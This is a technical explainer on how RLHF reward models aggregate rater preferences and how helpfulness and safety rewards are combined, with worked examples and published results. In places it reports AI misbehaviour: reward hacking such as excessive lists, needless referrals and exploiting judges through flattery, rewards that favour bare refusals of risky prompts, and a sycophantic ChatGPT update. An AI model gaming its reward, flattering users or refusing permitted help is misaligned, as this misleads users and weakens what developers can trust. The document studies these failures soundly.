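The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored each task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average score was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, against +0.375 for random neurons, so the two objectives seem to require different activity from the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to show much.

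### Training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who the rater is and, if a developer pools labels for several criteria, which criterion the rater was applying. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

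Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B has the highest sum of win rates against the other two, so the reward model gives B the highest score. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The model therefore predicts that a rater will choose B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters would.

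Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every other response, so the response with the larger sum on the right must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed way of sampling the pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

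The same arithmetic applies if the 60% and 40% are two kinds of label instead of two groups of people. If a share p of the labels are based on helpfulness (ranking A, B, C) and the rest on harmlessness (ranking B, C, A), then A's sum is 2p and B's is 2 − p, so A wins only if p is above two thirds. Raising the share of helpfulness labels from 60% to 70% would move A ahead of B. The mix of labels therefore determines how the reward model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, unless the prompt shows which standard applies.

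#### What else can change the winner

If raters had never seen C, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding near-identical versions of an answer can also change the winner, and language models often produce such versions. With four of them for A in the sample, each has a sum of 2.7 (counting each version's win rate against another as 0.5) and B has 2.6, so A now wins even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

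Many developers replace the individual choices for each pair of responses with the majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. If A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, A wins. Taking the majority vote may look like data cleaning, but it can decide which response wins.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to rank B last, B's sum would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, leaving A first with 1.2.

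#### Is Borda count a bad rule?

B is a reasonable winner because no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that divide them. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and -1 point to everyone else, including it adds an average of 1.2 points per student. But 80% of comparisons favor answers without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

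Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. Borda count matches that ranking in some cases, for example if raters' disagreement is spread in the same way for every response. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but two are enough under some assumptions.

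Real reward models can also do worse than Borda count, which always gives a response a higher score than another if every rater prefers it. A real model scores every response with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can reverse a unanimous preference. The proof covers a simplified model that adds up fixed features of each response, but later work extends the result to richer models.

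### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Recent work treats the voting rule as something developers should choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the standard requirements that Borda-like training violates. One is that a response should win if it beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, as A does. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design loss functions that correspond to other voting rules, so changing the loss changes which requirements the reward model meets.

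No score can represent a cycle of majority preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that no single response then represents the group. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by training a policy to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any other policy. In an idealised version, it would always choose A in the 60–40 example and mix the responses if there were a cycle. According to Halpern and colleagues, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit when each rater makes one comparison. But it counts every comparison equally, so it would leave out the Pell Grant too.

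### Three remedies and what they cost

A developer can ask raters about each criterion separately and record which question they answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling the answers. They measured how often reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers.

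| Training labels | Output | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | One score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | One score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, cautious use | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model identifies nearly all the harmful responses but is useless for judging helpfulness, and a single model trained on the pooled labels loses much of what the harmlessness model learned. A developer could keep both abilities by using two separate models, but would need a rule for combining their scores. Separate models also require labels for every criterion, and they can't correct for raters who understand the same question differently.

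The last two rows of the table show Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, which doesn't require knowing which criterion a rater used. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. It is trained so that a score drawn from the preferred response's distribution is likely to be higher than one drawn from the other's. A wide distribution is a sign of disagreement. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for both together.

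For uses that call for caution, the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. This more than halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful responses, with no further loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But this method gives nearly all the weight to the harshest judgement, whatever its reason, so a response that most raters love and a few hate would score badly. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

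#### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of raters, without needing to know in advance who belongs to which group. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters, and repeats. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

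$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r_u(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that reward.

The experiments first showed that a single reward model predicted a minority's choices poorly. When two groups were equal in size, the model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, the model's accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing. Chatbots trained on these rewards showed the same pattern. The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat the original model's, judged by each group's standards.

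| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin did better for both groups, at least in this simple setting. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, and the researchers fixed the number of groups at two. With real people, a developer would have to decide how many groups there are, and a very small group with unusual views could control the policy. Training several reward models also takes a lot of compute, and according to *MPO* (2025), balancing them can make training unstable.

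The result also depends on how each reward is scaled, so a group could look worst off only because of where zero is set for its Bradley–Terry scores or how widely they are spread.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with a single reward model must serve a group less well than a policy trained only for that group. The minimum gap they prove is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. MaxMin can spread these losses more evenly, but it can't remove them when groups want different answers to the same prompt, because it also produces one policy for everyone.

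*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds each rater's reward model as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions, without using fixed groups. It then combines the raters' rankings with an explicit voting rule. Anyone can see which rule applies, but the developer has to record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons to estimate each rater's weights.

### What one overall question hides

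Some developers may still prefer to ask raters only which response is better overall, in line with the argument from Chang's work, so that raters can weigh the criteria differently in each case. Labels for separate criteria record which response is safer, for example, but not how much safety matters in that conversation. One overall judgement also takes less of a rater's time than several.

The drawback is that nobody can inspect how the raters weighed the criteria. Anthropic's helpfulness question had this problem on a small scale, because it asked for the more "helpful and honest" response. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. In one test, the resulting reward model scored a confident but inaccurate account of how American presidential elections work much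 higher than an honest "I don't know". Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the workers missed such errors or noticed them but cared more about getting an answer.

If the workers had missed the errors, the developer would need better fact-checking. If they had noticed them, the developer would have to decide whether to accept how they weighed honesty against helpfulness. Developers could find out which had happened by asking raters both the overall question and the separate questions about a sample of the same pairs, then estimating how much each criterion affected the overall choice in different kinds of conversation.

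## How are separate reward scores combined in RLHF?

A developer who trains separate reward models for helpfulness and safety must turn their two scores into one training update. Published methods add the scores, switch between them, compress high scores before adding them, or maximise one reward while keeping the other within a limit. Each method implies how much of one reward to give up for a gain in the other, even if the developer never states this tradeoff.

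### Scores without a common zero or unit

Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, which can differ from one prompt to the next. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another, and still fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 2 might therefore belong to an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that learned scores can approximate the true reward, but only up to an added constant.

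This is harmless in a plain sum, because a constant shared by every response to a prompt drops out of the expected update. But it matters when a rule depends on a score's absolute value, such as a rule that treats every response scoring below 0.15 as unsafe.

A separate problem is that helpfulness and safety scores have no common unit, because neither model's training compares a point of one with a point of the other. The gaps between a model's scores depend both on how consistent the judges are and on how developers train the model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a helpfulness model in each of three rounds. In the last two, they added a small penalty on the square of every score, which pulls the scores closer together.

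### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$R = w\,R_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{safe}}$$

The weights are the same for every response, so a high enough score on one reward can make up for any low score on the other. In an example from Wang and colleagues, judges prefer one response to a reference answer 90% of the time on both criteria, and a second response 99% of the time on one criterion but only 45% on the other. With equal weights, the two responses have the same total reward.

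The two responses tie because adding Bradley–Terry scores multiplies odds. Lambert explains that a score is the logarithm of a response's "strength". The first response has odds of 9 to 1 on each criterion, and 9 × 9 = 81. The second has odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 11, and 99 × 9/11 is also 81. Odds have no upper limit, so a model can always compensate for a weakness by raising its strongest score.

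A developer can also rescale each reward before adding it, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the choice between two responses, but the division changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. Suppose the safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 2 on prompts that try to provoke harm. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of each safety point, while dividing by 2 halves it. Safety would therefore count four times as much if the developer measured the standard deviation on the ordinary prompts instead of the other set.

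Researchers often choose weights by trying several and keeping the best. Wang and colleagues tried nine values of w for their baseline weighted sum. The best was 0.6 for reinforcement learning, but 0.5 when they drew many responses from the model and kept the one with the highest total. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, add that the best weights depend on how long training lasts, because reward models become less reliable the more the policy is optimized against them. The evaluation metric used in the search determines how the rewards are traded off against each other, so another metric might have favoured other weights.

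### Switching from one reward to another

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open chatbot, describes a rule that uses one score at a time. Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The combined reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h both lie between 0 and 1. Three made-up responses to an untagged prompt show how the rule works.

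| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Useful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Very safe but useless | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A 0.02 drop in safety lowers the second response's reward by 0.76, but above the threshold, extra safety doesn't increase the reward. The rule also doesn't give safety strict priority, because the second response still gets a higher reward than the third. That ranking compares a safety score of 0.14 with a helpfulness score of 0.10 as if they were on the same scale.

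On a tagged prompt, helpfulness adds nothing to the reward. If a refusal has a safety score of 0.98 and a careful, useful answer has 0.95, training favours the refusal.

Meta's threshold of 0.15 was a compromise. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On untagged prompts, an unsafe response that scores above the threshold is rewarded for helpfulness alone. A fixed threshold is also reliable only if a score means the same thing for every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. Meta partly checked this by having three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with their ratings overall.

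After picking a score, Meta converted it back to an unbounded scale and "whitened" it, which means rescaling a set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. Because Meta rescaled the scores after picking them, the rescaling didn't change which response had the higher reward.

### Making high scores count for less

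Wang and colleagues wanted a sum that rewards responses for being good on every criterion. They subtract a reference score for the prompt from each reward, apply the function log σ, and add the results:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The reference score is the score of a response that counts as good enough. Subtracting it cancels any arbitrary constant that the reward model adds to all scores for that prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the difference is the probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference.

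Suppose two responses are (3, −1) and (1, 1) points above their references for helpfulness and safety.

| Response | Plain sum | Transformed sum | Chance of beating both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 2 | −0.05 − 1.31 = −1.36 | 26% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | 53% |

Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the transformed sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on both criteria. If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the idealised RLHF solution makes the balanced one about 2.1 times as likely as the other, whereas a plain sum leaves them equally likely.

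The calculation assumes that, for a given response, the judgements on the two criteria are independent. That may not hold if a judge who finds a response alarming also marks it down for helpfulness.

The relative weight of helpfulness and safety now varies from response to response. At (1, 1), equal small gains in either count the same. At (3, −1), a small gain in safety counts about 15 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

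This rule has no weights, but changing the references has a similar effect. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference by 2 points, the two responses' scores become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and they tie. If the developer raises it by 3 points instead, the lopsided response scores higher. For their combined training run, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the level that a quarter of the starting model's responses exceed, and the safety reference at the level that half exceed.

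#### Does the transform help?

They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A response counted as a win if a larger, separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum at every strength of KL penalty. The gap was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model and increasing the raw rewards no longer reliably improved its responses.

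This test suits the transform because a win requires exactly what the transform is designed to achieve. A developer willing to trade some safety for a large gain in helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum's responses.

The evidence on reward hacking doesn't depend on that choice of metric. When Wang and colleagues trained on one raw reward at a time, the helpfulness policy used more and more lists, and the harmlessness policy kept telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist. The transform reduced both habits considerably. With raw rewards, raising a response's win rate against the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the response ten times as likely, although people would hardly notice the difference. With the transform, the same change makes it only 1.01 times as likely. For responses that score below the reference, the transform is nearly a straight line, so a policy can still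 gain by exploiting errors there.

The reference is essential. When the researchers applied log σ without subtracting one, the results were worse than with the raw reward.

### Limiting harm instead of weighting it

Dai and colleagues maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. They needed a harm score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide, so annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A safe response posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. The annotators then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

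From the harmlessness data, the researchers trained a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Besides the usual comparison loss, it has a term for each safety label:

$$-\log \sigma(s \cdot C), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if harmful}, \; -1 \text{ if harmless}$$

This has the same effect as comparing every response with an imaginary borderline one whose cost is 0, so a positive cost indicates harm and a negative cost indicates safety. In tests, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' label for 96% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds.

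The original goal was for every response to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The developer can make the limit stricter by raising d. Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. A policy could exploit this by further lowering its costs on questions that carry no risk.

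#### How the multiplier finds a rate

To enforce the limit, training maximises R − λC, where the multiplier λ is the price of a point of harm in points of helpfulness. Training adjusts λ as it goes. Suppose a model can either refuse a request (R = 0, C = −1) or answer it in full (R = 2, C = 1). The two are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. The idealised solution for each price is:

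| λ | Probability of a full answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 10% | −0.8 |

If the developer sets the limit on average cost at 0, the right price is 1. If the limit is −0.8, it is 2.1. Training finds the price by repeating three steps:

1. The policy writes responses, the cost model scores them, and the program updates a moving average of the cost.
2. The program adds d to that average to get the excess J_C, then updates the multiplier by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C, where α is a small step size.
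3. The policy takes a step towards a higher (R − λC)/(1 + λ). The division keeps the update from growing as λ grows.

With a limit of −0.8, a starting Lagrange multiplier of 1 and α = 0.1, the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.8, and the multiplier rises to 1.08. If the policy adapts fully, it now answers 46% of the time, and the next update raises the multiplier to 1.17. The multiplier stops rising at 2.1, when the average cost meets the limit. If the multiplier overshoots 2.1, the average cost drops below the limit and the multiplier falls.

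In this ideal case, training with a fixed weight of 2.1 from the start would have produced the same policy. The earlier example of the robot with a limited battery was different because several policies tied at the critical weight. The KL penalty breaks such ties, so each weight has a single best policy. The main practical difference between a limit and a weight is therefore what the developer has to choose. To set a limit, the developer decides how much harm is acceptable, which people may find easier to judge than how much helpfulness makes up for a point of harm.

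#### Results from 2023

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. In their evaluation, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful than the original. The researchers collected new comparisons each round and, from the second round, added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers, so these gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

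A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of adjusting the multiplier during training. The researchers tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. With the most extreme weights, the model improved on one objective but got worse on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those of the adjusted multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well, so the advantage may come from adjusting the weight during training, or a better fixed weight may lie between those tested.

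In the same experiment, annotators agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. However, the annotation team had warned that annotators might find it hard to separate helpfulness from safety, so the researchers wrote guides with examples.

#### When the multiplier doesn't settle

Because the policy and the multiplier each respond to the other, they can circle the solution without reaching it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a family of simple games. In the smallest, one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0 and update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their first step takes them to (1, −0.1), increasing their distance from the solution from 1 to about 1.005. Each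 further step increases that distance by another 0.5% as they circle the solution.

Standard methods for constrained RLHF usually guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the solution, but developers release the last policy.

Li and colleagues address this with an "optimistic" update. Both players first take a provisional step, then return to where they were and take the real step, each responding to the other's provisional position. In the simple game, the first real step leads to (0.99, −0.1), which is 0.995 from the solution, so the players now spiral inwards. Li and colleagues prove that with exact updates over all possible distributions, the last policy converges to the best one that respects the limits. For a real network, they prove that the last policy ends up near that best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and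 on what the network can represent.

The proof requires that some policy satisfy every limit by some margin. If a developer sets limits that no policy can meet, the multiplier keeps growing. The limits apply to the learned scores, so convergence doesn't prevent harms that the cost model misses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that the model must satisfy with high probability. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the resources needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a chatbot.

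*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the chatbot generates text. An economic argument by Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, supports keeping the trade-off out of training. Under certain conditions, training on one fixed weighting discards information that users with other priorities would need, and no later adjustment can restore it. But if people find it hard to apply their own priorities to a model's output, building the weighting into training can be better.

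### Limiting rewards that stop being reliable

Safe RLHF sets its limits based on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Moskovitz and colleagues instead use limits to stop training from raising a reward score past the point where higher scores still indicate better quality.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text metrics in place of human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the reward values at which the score began to fall were different when the researchers considered both rewards together. A developer who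 finds a safe maximum for each reward separately may therefore choose the wrong pair of maximums.

Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while bringing each reward exactly to its turning point. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. This method scored better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose those weights and the same number to find the turning points. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

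The weights in this method depend on how far each reward can be trusted, not on which matters more, and finding that out requires some access to the true measure of quality. The experiment used only two rewards and a small model, and Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests with more rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding or reshaping rewards and stopping training early among the defences against over-optimisation. Early stopping is awkward with several rewards because each may become unreliable at a different time.

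### Rules and checklists

A developer can also write down what a good response should do and score responses on each item. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3 model judged responses against a list of safety rules. When asked for a score between 0 and 1, it nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1. Such coarse scores produce many ties, and in GRPO a group of responses that all tie provides no training signal.

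The researchers instead asked the judge model whether the response followed the rule and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. This produced finer scores, but they fluctuated when the rule was unrelated to the conversation, such as a rule about animals in a conversation about cybercrime. Adding "Irrelevant" as a third answer solved that problem. The probability still measures the judge's confidence that the response follows the rule, not how well the response follows it or how much the rule matters.

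The developer then has to combine the items into one score. Suppose a checklist for the question about storing cooked rice gives 3 points for a warning to cool it quickly, 2 for answering the question and 1 for brevity. An answer that misses only brevity earns 5 out of 6, and one that misses only the warning earns 3. The points show how much each item counts relative to the others, but an item's share of the total also depends on what else is on the list. If the user asks for a detailed answer and the developer drops the brevity item, the warning's share rises from a half to three fifths.

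Alternatively, a language model can read the whole checklist and give one overall score. It might give a very low score to an answer without the warning, or ignore the omission because the user has already put the rice in the fridge. Fixed points can't adjust to context in this way. But the relative weight of each item is then hidden, as it is when human raters answer one overall question.

Some items don't need a judge. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tries to imitate a learned reward model with features that people can inspect: length, repetition, relevance to the query and query type. The researchers trained a language model on this hand-built reward and checked whether the learned reward model's scores rose with it.

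### Who sets the rate, and what can a model exploit?

The rules for combining rewards differ in who sets the trade-offs between rewards and in how a policy trained to maximize the combined score can exploit it.

| Rule | Who or what sets the exchange rate | What a policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The developer's weights, together with each score's units | Whichever reward is easiest to raise, without limit |
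| Switch | The tags on prompts and the threshold | The reward that is switched off |
| Transformed sum | The reference responses | Errors in scores that are still below the reference |
| Limit on average harm | Training, once the developer has set the limit | Very safe responses that offset harmful ones |
| Checklist with points | The author of the points | Wording that satisfies an item without its purpose |
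| Checklist with an overall judge | The judge, case by case | The judge's tastes |

How easily a policy can exploit a reward depends partly on the reward's source. Shen and colleagues report that policies exploit rule-based checkers through loopholes in format, length or test cases, and language-model judges through long-windedness and flattery. They consider trained reward models the most vulnerable. In a weighted sum, a single weak reward can mislead the policy. Requiring every score to be good reduces the effect of one inflated score, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that all the rewards share.

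### What training reports disclose

Reports on recent models describe mixtures of rewards from all of these sources. Shen and colleagues summarise three from China. QwQ's developers used programs that check mathematics and code, and added a general reward model and other rule-based checks in later stages. Kimi k1.5's developers combined verifiable rewards, learned reward models and an explicitly weighted reward for length. GLM-4.5V, which handles images as well as text, has a reward system covering many subjects, with a checker adapted to each. Its developers found that a weak reward for one ability could disrupt training on all the others.

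The trade-off set by a weight is especially easy to see with a length reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and the length reward runs from 0 for the longest answer to 1 for the shortest. With a weight of 0.2 on length, going from the longest answers to the shortest raises the total reward as much as a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy. Shen and colleagues warn that if the weight is too large, the length reward can displace the main objective. LASER, one method they describe, avoids part of this problem by giving the length reward only to correct answers.

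OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It also gives credit for both direct answers and indirect help, such as a safe alternative, so a bare refusal is no longer the only safe response to a risky question. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and more helpful than the older o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found similar benefits in controlled experiments.

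Changing the mixture of rewards can make a model behave worse, as happened with a failed update to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

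A new reward can change which answer scores higher even with a fairly small weight. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the developer keeps the main reward's weight at 1 and adds the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the ratings give the flattering answer a 1.2-point advantage, so its combined score is 0.2 points higher.

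## Why do the chosen weights often fail to set the balance?

If a developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, a one-point gain in correctness should count as much as a two-point gain in brevity, but training may not preserve that ratio. GRPO and similar algorithms rescale rewards before each update, which can change how much each reward counts. Some rewards are also much easier to raise than others, and a model may maximise an easy one almost regardless of its weight.

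### Adding first or normalising first

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards together, then normalise the totals using the group's mean and standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that this can give identical advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The table compares the two methods for a pair of responses and two yes/no rewards.

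| Total rewards of the two responses | Advantages if added first (GRPO) | Advantages if normalised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

(The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because its formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of responses.) Under GDPO, a response that earns both rewards when its rival earns neither gets a larger advantage than one that earns only a single reward. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

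Adding the rewards first still ranks the responses to any one question correctly by their totals, but it loses the size of the gaps between them and any difference between responses with equal totals. It may be right, though, to treat responses with equal totals the same. Suppose one response out of four earns only reward 1, two earn only reward 2, and the last earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58, as equal weights should. GDPO gives 0.73 to the response with reward 1 and 0.42 to the two with reward 2, because reward 1 is rarer in this group.

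Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. But some of the extra distinctions reflect how rarely a reward is earned rather than anything the developer asked for. GDPO also fails to separate some responses that earn different rewards. If each of three responses earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the advantages cancel to zero, although the paper gives this as a case where they don't.

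### Tool calling and mathematics

NVIDIA's team first trained two small versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 to call software tools. One reward checked the output's format, and the other compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones. The table shows averages over five runs on a standard tool-calling test.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
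| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) also get different advantages if the division is left out, but here the model never learned the format. GDPO did best, though part of its gain may come from changing the balance between the rewards, not only the order of the two steps. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness had six times the range in a plain sum. GDPO removed that difference by normalising each reward separately.

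The team trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
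| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

All three models gave much shorter answers after training and became less accurate on these hard problems, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. On easier tests, training often raised accuracy. The 1.5B model's score on AMC problems, for example, rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly ahead on some of these tests.

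The 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

### Halving a weight with little effect

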